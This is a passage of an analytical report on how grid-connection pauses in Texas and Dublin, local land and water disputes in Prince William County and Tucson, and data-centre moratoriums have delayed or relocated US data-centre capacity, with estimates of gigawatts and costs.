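3. ERCOT checks every quarter whether the grid would stay stable with the next set of sites switched on. To start drawing power in the first three months of 2027, a site had to qualify by 1 August 2026, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Prerequisites for the Quarterly Stability Assessment* (2026).
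4. ERCOT gives final approval to energise the site, meaning to connect it and let it draw power.

Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets conditions for joining this queue. A developer must show that it controls its site, for example with a deed, a lease or an option to buy. It must pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept curtailment, which means cutting its use of grid power when supply is dangerously short. It must also disclose any similar requests it has made, because a developer looking for one site may ask for power at several.

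When a data centre locates beside an existing power plant, the law also requires that ERCOT still be able to use that plant for everyone else in an emergency. ERCOT's chief executive notes in a presentation, *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), that this requirement applies only to plants that existed before September 2025, so a developer who brings a new plant avoids it.

A $100,000 fee is trivial for a campus that costs billions. Batch Zero also requires developers to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. For a 1 GW campus that is $50 million, or about 0.2 percent of what the Abilene campus cost per gigawatt. That is a negligible sum for a large AI company, but probably a significant one for a landowner hoping to sell a site with a place in the queue.

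### Why most of the queue is speculative

In April 2026 ERCOT was assessing more than 410 GW of large-load requests. By June the total was about 474 GW, a figure Governor Greg Abbott quoted in August, and about 90 percent of it was for data centres. ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023, according to TheEnergyMag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects US data centres to need 66 GW in 2027, less than a sixth of what developers have requested for data centres in Texas alone.

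Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the April total as "phantom" demand, which leaves about 100 GW. They sell a competing count of data centres, so they have an interest in calling the public figures wrong. But ERCOT's own figures also suggest that the total is inflated. The table gives Vegas's figures for how ready the projects were on 28 July 2026, with average sizes calculated from his totals.

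| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible, needs more study | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
| Excluded: no computer model submitted | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Excluded: no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

More than half of the capacity had no qualifying study. The top two rows total 90 GW, close to the amount Knuhtsen and colleagues consider real. The projects closest to construction are about half the size of those that still need a study, perhaps because it is easy to request a gigawatt before anyone has to build the substation.

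Many eligible projects also had trouble with the computer model ERCOT requires of how each site will behave on the grid. Only about 18 percent of the 290 models ERCOT had reviewed by August were acceptable the first time, partly because developers were new to the format and submitted their data in widely different ways.

Knuhtsen and colleagues say that Senate Bill 6 began to slow speculative filings, but any effect on the size of the queue is hard to see. The queue grew by more than 60 GW between April and June, though developers may have been hurrying to qualify before the July deadlines. Those deadlines had a much larger effect, excluding 294 GW from the first batch.

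It is much less certain how much of the remainder will be built. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that ERCOT officials think 65 GW is the part most likely to be built by 2032. The research firm BloombergNEF expects only 8.25 GW of new data centres on the ERCOT grid through 2030, for a total of just over 17 GW. The officials' figure is about eight times BloombergNEF's forecast of new capacity, a gap that the two extra years can't explain.

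BloombergNEF's forecast looks low. In August, 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency mines needed only ERCOT's final approval, and their projected demand within five years totals 6.6 GW. AEP Texas, one of the state's utilities, has 41 GW of contracted load that complies with Senate Bill 6, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. But 65 GW is probably high, because a site's requested peak is the most it might ever use, and some contracts will lapse. The true figure is probably between the two, but that range is wide.

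### The pause

On 3 August 2026 Abbott ordered ERCOT and the commission to audit every data centre in the connection process before approving any more. According to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), the audit must cover each project's owners, tax breaks, water use, power supply and plans to limit noise and other nuisance. ERCOT must refuse any project that doesn't comply. The law firm points out that the order is not a moratorium on development, and developers could keep building while they waited.

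The same day, ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped giving final approval to data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

Abbott complained that only 17 percent of data centres had answered a mandatory state survey of their water use, and fewer than 30 percent had answered a voluntary one. He was also running for re-election and led by one percentage point in a Fox News poll. A year earlier he had been courting AI companies. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, thought the pause was too weak and wanted a moratorium until the legislature met. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, accepted the audit and asked the state to do it quickly.

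An ERCOT official said the operator had already planned to check Batch Zero projects over the following months, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT originally planned to check a sample of projects after classifying them, but now it has to check all of them before classifying them. It can ask for purchase orders for equipment with long lead times, signed building contracts, proof of a customer and bank statements. Its staff also planned to visit some sites whose developers want power before April 2027.

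There is a decent case for screening projects early, because ERCOT uses Batch Zero to forecast demand and utilities build lines to meet the forecast. If the forecast includes projects that will never be built, other customers may pay for lines that nobody needs. But screening also delays viable projects.

The delay pushed back other deadlines. The commission approved a set of extensions on 20 August. On 3 September, ERCOT told the utilities how it had provisionally classified their projects (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). The study was due to begin by 2 September and finish by 9 April 2027. ERCOT has kept the April date for now but acknowledged that it will probably miss it (Nguyen, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Deadline Extensions*). If the work starts in mid-December and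 takes as long as planned, the results will arrive in late July.

On 21 September, Abbott widened the pause by telling the state's environmental agency, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, to suspend data-centre permits until ERCOT finishes its audit, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). This matters most for sites that generate their own electricity. A campus with no grid connection doesn't need ERCOT's approval, but its gas engines or turbines do need an air permit. Developers could therefore avoid the first order by building off-grid, but since the September order, those who didn't already have their permits can't do so until the audit ends.

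As of early December 2026, ERCOT was scheduled to file its audit reports on 10 December and the commission to discuss them on 17 December, so approvals could resume before the end of the year. However, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) describes December as a target, and the commission could still ask for more.

### Which projects did the pause delay?

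BloombergNEF estimated that the pause affected 49.8 GW of projects, about 20 percent of the US pipeline, Utility Dive reported. That is nearly all the capacity the firm tracks in Texas, and more than 70 percent of it is at an early stage. The firm expected only about 1.2 GW of new data centres to open on the ERCOT grid between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027, about one-fortieth of the affected capacity.

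The sizes in this table come from ERCOT (2026) and Vegas. The last column assumes that approvals resume on 17 December.

| Group | Size | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres already operating | | none |
| Sites of 25–75 MW | 157 requests, 8.8 GW | can still connect, but must answer the audit's questions |
| Large sites awaiting only final approval in 2026 | 17 sites, 6.6 GW at peak | up to four and a half months late |
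| Large loads due in January–March 2027 | 6 sites, 2.0 GW | little or none |
| Large loads due in April–June 2027 | up to 17 sites, 6.9 GW | little or none |
| Projects that need the Batch Zero study | 114 GW | results about three and a half months late, for power from 2028 |

One of the August extensions let the sites due in early 2027 avoid this delay. Under the normal rules, ERCOT couldn't include a project in the quarterly stability check until it had a final classification, so these sites would have missed the check and then their opening dates, even if the audit ended on time. ERCOT got permission to include them provisionally, but they still need to pass the audit before they can draw power.

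Factories and other large consumers that aren't data centres or cryptocurrency mines could still get approval. The exemption for smaller sites also allows some useful capacity, since its 75 MW limit is about half the power xAI's first Memphis cluster was using in September 2024.

Campuses that already had power seem to have carried on. Epoch AI estimates that the fifth and sixth buildings at Abilene opened in September, after the order. Core Scientific, a data-centre company, said its 371 MW site at Denton falls outside Batch Zero. Another 1,031 MW at its Pecos and Hunt sites got conditional classifications, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*. That total includes 300 MW of existing capacity at Pecos, and work had begun at Hunt.

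The 17 finished sites were actually delayed. A site ready on 3 August loses four and a half months, and one ready in November loses about a month. But the 6.6 GW is their expected demand after five years of growth, and they would have used much less in 2026.

BloombergNEF estimated that lost revenue could reach $8 billion by the first quarter of 2027, assuming that 60 percent of the delayed capacity is for AI. It values AI computing at $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month, about twice SemiAnalysis's estimate of rental revenue. If 60 percent of the 1.2 GW sat idle for the whole pause, the loss would be $5.7 billion at BloombergNEF's price and about $3 billion at SemiAnalysis's. Both of these figures are upper limits, because some of the 1.2 GW opened before August and some was not due until 2027.

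If the audit ends on time, it should have little effect on Texas's total capacity before 2028, because the Batch Zero study allocates power only from 2028 and the most advanced projects keep the capacity they already had. Later projects could lose more time. If a site needs a new transmission line that can't be planned until the study finishes, a study that is three and a half months late may delay the site by as much.

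The effect of the permit suspension is harder to judge. A site that already has its air permit should lose no time, but one that was about to get a permit for its gas engines in late September would lose nearly three months, which would probably delay its completion by the same amount.

Small developers are the most at risk from the audit. A partner at the law firm Baker Botts told Webb that smaller companies can't afford to keep their financing in place through it, and that one client had asked whether it was too late to get its $50,000 per megawatt back. If small developers drop out, better-funded projects could take their share of the grid, and Texas might lose little capacity overall.

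The legislature poses a bigger risk, since it meets in January 2027 and could change the connection rules again. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick has also called on regulators to reject $33 billion of new high-voltage lines. Projects in later batches may already have to wait years for more transmission, and without those lines they would wait longer.

### Dublin since 2021

Dublin is one of Europe's largest clusters of data centres, and its grid filled up earlier. Data centres used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14 percent in 2021, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid companies to judge each new data centre on three things:

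- whether it would be in a part of the country where the grid was already short of capacity
- whether it could bring generators or storage at least equal to its own demand
- whether it could cut its demand when the grid operator asked.

Dublin was the most constrained area, and EirGrid, the national grid operator, indicated that it was unlikely to offer new connections there before 2028. This was never formally a ban, but it had much the same effect on developers without a contract.

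Developers who already had contracts kept them and continued building. Irish data centres used about 4.0 terawatt-hours in 2021 (an average of about 460 MW) and 7.0 in 2024 (about 800 MW), when their share of the country's electricity reached 22 percent. Consumption grew by three quarters in the first three years of the restriction because companies were filling sites that the grid operator had already agreed to supply. The restriction mostly affects the sites that would have followed, so electricity use in those years is a poor measure of its effect.

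In December 2025 the regulator replaced this with a new policy that lets data centres apply again, on expensive terms. A new data centre must provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, that can match the power it requests from the grid, and must offer that supply to the electricity market. Within six years, it must also cover 80 percent of its yearly use with new Irish renewable energy. Grid companies can still take local shortages into account.

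Ireland now asks data centre developers to build a power station, whereas Texas only asks them to switch off in an emergency. A well-funded company can build one, but it will compete for equipment with xAI and other developers who generate their own power. A project that first applied under the new Irish policy in 2026 is unlikely to add much capacity before 2028 or 2029.

The destinations of the blocked projects are only partly known. Some developers stayed in Ireland and asked for gas connections to generate their own power. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for another data centre at Grange Castle, partly because the grid lacked capacity. The same year, The Register reported that Amazon's cloud business was limiting some customers' use of servers that need a lot of power in Ireland and pointing them to other regions, such as Sweden. Companies rarely announce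 that a building in one country replaces one they couldn't build in another, so nobody can add up how many megawatts of capacity moved abroad. Some of the data centre growth in the Nordic countries would have happened anyway, since power there is cheap.

### When a pause moves capacity instead of delaying it

A developer whose site is on hold can wait or build somewhere else. Moving makes sense if the other site would open sooner:

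pause > time to open a site elsewhere − time still needed here

A hypothetical Texas site is six months from opening when the pause begins. A new site on the grid would take about 30 months, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' average, so moving would save time only if the pause lasted more than 24 months. The Texas pause should last four and a half months, so the developer would wait and the capacity would arrive late. If the site needed those six months for construction anyway, the pause would not delay it.

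In Dublin in early 2022, a developer with no contract could expect to wait six years for a grid connection. A site in another country would have opened sooner even if it took four years, so the capacity moved. The halt therefore delayed that capacity by at most the time between when the Dublin site would otherwise have opened and when the replacement site did. For a company that already had a site under way elsewhere, there might have been no delay.

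Texas projects at an early stage are closer to the Dublin case, because their owners have spent little and would be starting from nothing in any state. Even a short pause would make another state with equally fast connections the better choice. But the average wait for grid power in crowded US markets is already more than four years, so most would probably still do better to stay in Texas. A site in another state would also need local consent, which is getting harder to win in many places.

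A company that had planned to install its chips in one of the 17 finished Texas sites could also install them in another powered building, if it had one to spare.

All of this assumes that developers know how long a pause will last. On 14 August ERCOT said only that its audit would take several months but less than nine. Six days later it published a timetable ending in December, but nobody yet knows what the legislature will do in 2027. A cautious company might start a second site in another state to protect its schedule, but that site would need transformers and electricians that other projects are waiting for.

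## Prince William County and Tucson: disputes over land and water

Most local disputes are about a single site, whereas the pauses in Texas and Dublin affected nearly every developer who needed a connection. In Prince William County, Virginia, homeowners overturned the approval of one of the largest data centre campuses ever proposed. Near Tucson, Arizona, residents persuaded the city to refuse water to a much smaller campus, but the developer redesigned it and started building.

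### The Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway would have put 37 data centre buildings on 2,100 acres near Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project* (Andrews, 2026) gives the project's total floor area as 23 million square feet.

The Digital Gateway project began in late 2020, when landowners and homeowners approached members of the county board about selling their land to data centre developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). In November 2022 the board amended its comprehensive plan, the county's long-term guide to land use, to allow data centres there. Potomac Local News' *Digital Gateway Projects Halted* reports that the board approved three rezonings by four votes to three in December 2023, after a hearing of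 about 27 hours. Compass Datacenters planned to build part of the campus, and QTS, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, the rest.

Opponents didn't want large buildings beside a battlefield, or new substations, power lines and construction traffic in a rural area. They included preservationists and tribal leaders as well as homeowners, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?* (2026). Supporters expected hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue for the county. QTS said the project would have brought tens of billions in investment and thousands of jobs.

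### The defect in the public notice

In January 2024 a homeowners' association, local residents and the American Battlefield Trust filed two lawsuits. According to WTOP's *Judge voids Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County*, twelve residents of the Oak Valley neighbourhood argued that the timing of the county's newspaper advertisements for the hearing broke state law or the county's own ordinance. They also argued that the county hadn't made the application documents available when the first advertisement ran.

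A county judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously agreed on 31 March 2026. It held that the rezonings were void *ab initio*, as Boleman (2026) reported in *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*. In other words, they never had any legal effect, so the developers had no approval to amend or rely on.

Judge Stuart Raphael said that the legislature had chosen to require this notice and that ignoring the requirement "would undo that legislative choice", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Residents also need time with the documents to comment on them usefully. Late advertising can therefore be a serious reason to cancel a campus, although it can look trivial after a 27-hour hearing that opponents evidently knew about.

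The county could have advertised properly and voted again, but the project had passed by only one vote and its support was disappearing. The board and Compass gave up their appeals in April 2026. QTS continued alone until 2 July, when it withdrew and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Five days later the board unanimously refused to change its plan to accommodate another data centre site of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). A second vote on the Digital Gateway would probably have failed too. The procedural mistake gave opponents more than two years in which the politics could change.

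The courts left the 2022 plan amendment in place, so another developer could still apply to rezone the land. The application would need a new hearing and a new majority.

The law firm Williams Mullen warns that challengers in major land-use disputes will often be able to show they have the right to sue. Elsewhere, a California judge overturned Imperial County's approval of a data centre of nearly a million square feet in September 2026, ruling that officials had illegally shielded it from state environmental review (Suzuki (2026), in *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). Two companies have also sued Loudoun County, next to Prince William, for refusing their applications for a data centre and a substation, as Key (2026) reported in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*.

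A forecaster should therefore be careful about counting a site as approved on the day of the vote. The Digital Gateway's rezonings stood for 20 months before the first ruling, but anyone who built during that time risked owning a data centre on land not zoned for one.

### How much capacity did Virginia lose?

QTS gave up about 31 months after winning the vote and five years after the county began changing its plan. Probably no computing power was lost before 2028, because the site had no prospect of getting electricity early. At Northern Virginia's average wait of seven years for a 100 MW connection, one requested on the day of the vote would have arrived around the end of 2030.

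The later loss of capacity could be large. Plans for Project Blue, the Tucson campus, include up to 2.25 million square feet of buildings. Its first phase will draw 286 MW, and the developer has suggested 400–600 MW for the full site. At the full site's power per square foot, the Digital Gateway would have drawn very roughly 4 to 6 GW. Some of that power would have run ordinary cloud services instead of AI.

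Much of this capacity could move elsewhere without coming online any later. A developer who joined a four-year queue for power at another site in July 2026 would get power in mid-2030, slightly before the Digital Gateway might have. This assumes the developer can find suitable land with a shorter queue.

### Why suitable land is scarce

A large campus needs hundreds of acres in one piece, near a high-voltage line and a fibre-optic route, in a place where the local government will allow it. Few parcels meet all these conditions. A developer can pay for a new line, but it has to cross other people's land and may take longer to build than the data centre.

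Northern Virginia had fibre and power early. The internet companies UUNET and AOL moved their headquarters to Ashburn, in Loudoun County, in the late 1990s, and AOL installed a huge fibre network around its campus, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*. Data centres followed and eventually used up much of the spare transmission capacity. Loudoun has stopped automatically approving data centres on land zoned for them, so more of the remaining sites need a political decision.

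Land costs developers far less than waiting for power. Pima County, Arizona, received a net $20.86 million for Project Blue's 290 acres, according to Schutte (2026), in *Pima County Directs $20.8 Million in Project Blue Land Sale Proceeds*. That is about $72,000 an acre, and 0.6 percent of the $3.6 billion investment planned for the first phase. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that delaying 286 MW by a year would cost around $1.5 billion, which is more than 70 times the price of the land. A developer could sensibly pay many times the local price for a site that would get power a year sooner. This helps explain why some owners in Prince William County were so keen to sell, and why price alone rarely determines where a data centre goes.

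AI companies have more choice about where to build than cloud companies do. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page, cloud data centres need to be near population centres to serve customers well. Clusters that train AI models have much less need to be near users, which is partly why OpenAI could build in Abilene. The loss of land in Northern Virginia therefore probably matters more for cloud computing than for the dates in AI scenarios.

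### Project Blue's first plan

Project Blue is on county land just outside Tucson's city limits. County memos from 2023 named Amazon's cloud business as the future operator, and officials had promised to keep its identity secret for up to five years. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted three to two to sell the land to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. They expected the first building to open in 2027 and the campus to be finished in 2029, according to Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025).

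The plan depended on Tucson annexing the land, because the city would supply water only if it did. The campus would have used drinking water for at most its first two years, then treated wastewater from an 18-mile pipeline. Beale offered to build the pipeline and related works for more than $100 million and give them to the city. Beale also promised to replace all the water the campus used, for example by paying for conservation.

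Beale Infrastructure's *Project Blue* (2025), a presentation to residents, estimated that the first phase would use an average of 440 acre-feet of water a year. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons. The full campus and a second site would have used 1,910 acre-feet. Tucson's customers use 108,000 acre-feet a year, and the city counted almost 73,000 more as available.

On 6 August 2025 the council voted unanimously to end negotiations. The amount of water was one objection. Residents also resented the secrecy, and critics doubted that the city could enforce the promise to replace the water. In *Position on Project Blue*, council member Dahl also objected to the energy use and the effect on air quality. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the campus would have been the largest customer of both the electric and water utilities.

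### Three words for cooling

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the operator has to get that heat out of the building. Evaporative cooling removes about two thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat per litre of water evaporated. The evaporated water is lost, so the site needs a constant supply.

A site that ran at 286 MW all year and removed all its heat by evaporating water would consume about 3,000 acre-feet. Project Blue's first phase would have used about a seventh of that, so the design presumably relied on outside air for much of the year. Data centres in cool climates need evaporation even less. Amazon says in *Just back from WEFTEC* that its data centres in places like Ohio use water for cooling only 3 percent of the year.

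In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates between the computers and a heat exchanger. Oracle (2026) compares the liquid to radiator fluid in a car. In *The facts about Project Jupiter water usage* (2026), Oracle says the one-time fill for the Jupiter campus is about 2.5 million gallons, while evaporative cooling can take millions of gallons a day. That comparison seems fair for such a large site, since scaling up Project Blue's original plan to Jupiter's size gives about 3 million gallons a day.

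The term "closed loop" can mislead because it describes only how heat travels inside the site. Some data centres with a closed loop indoors still evaporate water outdoors to cool the liquid in the loop. Project Jupiter and the new Project Blue design avoid this by using air cooling, in which fans blow outside air over coils that contain the warm liquid. On hot days the air may not cool the liquid enough, so the site has to run compressors, as an ordinary air conditioner does.

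### Exchanging water for electricity

Six weeks after the council's vote, Beale announced an air-cooled, closed-loop design. The maximum power stayed at 286 MW, and Beale acknowledged that more of it would go to cooling and less to computing.

| | Plan before the vote | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Water use, first phase | 440 acre-feet a year | 17–22 acre-feet a year, plus 1–3 million gallons to fill the loop |
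| Source | city water, then treated wastewater | two wells on the site |
| Maximum power | 286 MW | 286 MW |
| Expected operator | Amazon | none signed by December 2025 |
| Projected city tax revenue over ten years | $97 million | none |

Amazon says evaporative cooling can cut a data centre's energy use by 25–35 percent at the height of summer, but it has an interest in defending its use of water. The saving is also likely to be smaller for liquid-cooled AI chips, because the liquid that reaches them can be fairly warm. A milder assumption is that cooling and other equipment add 15 percent to the computers' power with evaporation and 30 percent without it. This table applies both assumptions to a 286 MW supply on the hottest days.

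| Assumption | Computers with evaporative cooling | Computers with air cooling | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and other equipment add 15 or 30 percent | 249 MW | 220 MW | 29 MW |
| Evaporation saves 25 percent | 249 MW | 187 MW | 62 MW |
| Evaporation saves 35 percent | 249 MW | 162 MW | 87 MW |

If the operator installs only as many computers as it can run on the hottest afternoon, it loses this capacity all year. It could instead install more and slow some down when it is hot.

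On the mildest assumption, Beale gave up 29 MW of computing to save about 420 acre-feet of water a year. At SemiAnalysis's lower figure for rental revenue, 29 MW brings in about $290 million a year, before the cost of the chips. The city had planned to charge about $750 per acre-foot to pay for replacing the water, or about $315,000 for 420 acre-feet. The water was therefore worth far more to an operator than the city planned to charge. Beale could have offered much more money, but that probably would not have changed the vote.

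Some of the saving may also reappear as water use elsewhere, because many power stations evaporate water for their own cooling.

### How the developer went on without the city

Water was the only thing the project needed that Tucson controlled. The county had already rezoned the land and agreed to sell it. The sale was conditional on annexation, but Beale said only Beale could waive that condition, This Is Tucson reported.

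On 3 December 2025 the state's utility regulator approved the power agreement by four votes to one. The electric utility has a legal duty to serve customers in its area, and commissioners argued that rejecting the agreement would only have removed protections for other customers, including minimum payments and a termination fee. The utility is due to start supplying power in 2027 and provide the full 286 MW by 2028, according to AZ Luminaria's *Arizona Corporation Commission gives green light to Project Blue power agreement* (2025).

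The sale closed on 24 December. In January the state approved two wells, which may pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, more than four times what Beale says it will need. Crews had begun work on the site by April 2026.

Opponents in Prince William County were fighting a rezoning that the developers needed and could not replace. But in Tucson, Beale could replace the city's water with electricity and a small amount of groundwater.

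Beale apparently lost its customer over the redesign. Three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon left because its operations weren't compatible with air cooling, and that Beale was negotiating with Meta. Beale told regulators that it could design the buildings to suit any customer.

The new design didn't satisfy opponents, who still expected the data centre to push up electricity bills. They also objected that Beale might meet its promise of clean power by buying credits instead of having new solar or wind farms built. Beale responds that the project will pay for its own electrical equipment, bring 3,000 construction jobs and 180 permanent ones, and generate $152 million in county and state taxes over ten years (Beale Infrastructure (2025)). Residents won most of what they wanted on water, but the city lost its projected tax revenue and the pipeline, and still got a large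 data centre next door.

### How late is Project Blue?

The vote itself caused little delay. The original plan could not have had all its approvals before Tucson's final zoning vote, planned for 18 November 2025, and the land sale closed only about five weeks after that date.

Water for construction caused more visible trouble. In late April 2026 the contractor used city water to control dust, and Tucson's city manager objected and demanded two acre-feet of water credits in return. The city revoked the contractor's meter, the county cited the contractor for dust, and Beale paused site work while it looked for another water source, according to the Arizona Daily Star. In July a local recycling business stopped selling the crews water after a public backlash (Cree (2026), in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*).

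Kunichoff (2026) reported in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that Beale now says it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028. The earlier target of 2027 was for the first building, not the whole phase, so the two dates don't show a full year's delay. Adding Phillips-Robins and colleagues' 25-month average for sites on the grid to the planned vote date of November 2025 gives December 2027, and adding it to April 2026 gives May 2028. A delay of five months to a year seems likely, and finding an operator could add to it.

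Even if a full year's delay to the first phase left all 286 MW missing at the end of 2027, the shortfall would be only about 0.6 percent of the 50 GW that Dean's forecast places in the US. Amazon may also have put its computers in another building, in which case some of the capacity arrived on time elsewhere.

### Does water limit how much gets built?

Project Blue suggests that water mainly affects where companies build and how they cool the computers. Tucson had enough water for the campus, by the city's own figures, but the developer still managed to do without nearly all of it. Other companies are also trying to use less water. Microsoft is piloting closed-loop cooling in Phoenix, according to Real Estate Daily News. Amazon says the sites it owns and operates took 2 percent less water in 2025 than in 2024, although it had more buildings.

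SpaceX has also proposed a $50 billion AI campus in the desert near Willcox, elsewhere in southern Arizona, and faces questions about water at a hearing on 9 December (Migoya (2026), in *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

Disputes over small amounts of water can still stop work for a while. In August 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court ordered Project Jupiter to stop using well water for construction, according to *New Mexico Supreme Court Pauses Illegal Water Use for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, the environmental group that brought the case. The court restored access about a month later, Kinsey (2026) reported in *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center*. A closed-loop cooling design doesn't prevent such disputes, because crews need water to keep down dust long before they install the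 cooling.

Limits on water can also reduce the total indirectly, because air cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Suppose that half of the 50 GW in Dean's forecast would have used evaporative cooling, and that this half switched to air. On the milder assumption above, running the same computers would take about 3 GW more at peak. That is slightly more than the planned capacity of Project Jupiter's power plant, and utilities would have to supply it on the hottest afternoons, when other customers are running air conditioners.

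## Town, county and state bans on new data centres

Residents of Prince William County and Tucson fought particular projects. In 2026 hundreds of local governments went further and stopped new data centres in general, often before anyone had proposed one. Some banned them outright, but most of the local measures are moratoriums that give officials time to write rules, as Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you*.

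### How far the restrictions have spread

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a ban or moratorium on new data centres by 7 October 2026, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other counts are lower, perhaps because they are older or leave out expired measures. The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* puts the total above 300. The number of active moratoriums listed on one newsletter's dashboard more than tripled, from 55 in April to 183 by August, according to Interconnected's *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*.

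*Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, an article by the cooling vendor Iceotope, counts at least 42 new local bans between 2 June and 29 July, or about five a week. The measures it describes vary in scope. Seattle's council voted unanimously on 9 June to freeze new large data centres, after receiving more than 98,000 emails. Sarasota County in Florida stopped projects of 50 MW or more.

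The US has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 500 is little more than 1 percent of them. Whether anyone wanted to build there matters more. Knuhtsen and colleagues looked at four Indiana counties with moratoriums (Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White) and found that none had a data centre, and SemiAnalysis's database listed only early-stage plans for them. A county with no serious proposals gives up very little by passing a moratorium, which probably makes it easier to pass one.

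### What the states have done

Maine came close to passing the first statewide moratorium. On 6 April 2026, its House of Representatives approved a bill to stop construction of large data centres until November 2027 and set up a council to evaluate new proposals, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). The governor vetoed the bill later that month. The veto saved almost no capacity, since the whole state had less than 5 MW planned, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

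In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 created the first statewide moratorium on new large data centres, according to Jones Day's *Texas pauses data center approvals for statewide audit* (2026). It pauses environmental permits for projects of 50 MW and above. That is small for an AI site, so the order covers most of them. A site that already has its environmental permits should be able to continue.

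Oregon had already frozen the use of state land for data centres, and on 9 October it also stopped issuing them air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). Together with the Texas pause, this means states run by both parties have used permits to hold up construction.

A national moratorium looks much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced one in March, but it has gained little support in Congress, partly because members of both parties worry about falling behind China, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

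### Two counts of the damage

Estimates of how much these restrictions matter differ enormously. The table compares the two that journalists cite most.

| | Data Center Watch | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | capacity in moratorium areas that is likely to be late |
| Early 2026 | January–March: 75 projects, about $130 billion | |
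| Later in 2026 | April–June: 45 projects, $68 billion | October: 3 projects, about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW |
| What the publisher sells | reports on opposition to data centres | data and forecasts on data-centre construction |

The first-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and the second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, Fortune (2026) reported. It then almost stopped growing, reaching 843 by the second-quarter report, with at least one group in every state except Hawaii.

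The dollar totals don't rise steadily either. Data Center Watch put the total for the second quarter of 2025 at $98 billion, $30 billion more than for the same quarter of 2026. A few very large projects can probably change a quarter's total by that much.

SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and estimated in September that about 1.5 GW of capacity faced delay, out of roughly 20 GW in places with local restrictions. By mid-October the estimate was 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11 percent, not counting the permit freeze in Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to open in the US in 2027, so the delayed capacity would be 6 percent of that year's total even if all of it had been due then.

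Most moratoriums don't delay data centre projects, because they don't cover the site, don't affect the permits the project still needs, or aren't in force when it needs them. Some projects already had legal protection when the moratorium passed, and others wouldn't need the affected approval until after it expired. However, the estimate includes only three delayed projects, so a delay to one more large campus could raise it considerably.

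#### Who does the counting

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a company that does AI research and red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses) (Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*). Data Center Watch publishes short summaries for free and sells the full reports, one of which cost $2,500. Its customers pay to learn about political risk and will pay more if the risk looks large, though it describes its research as objective and nonpartisan.

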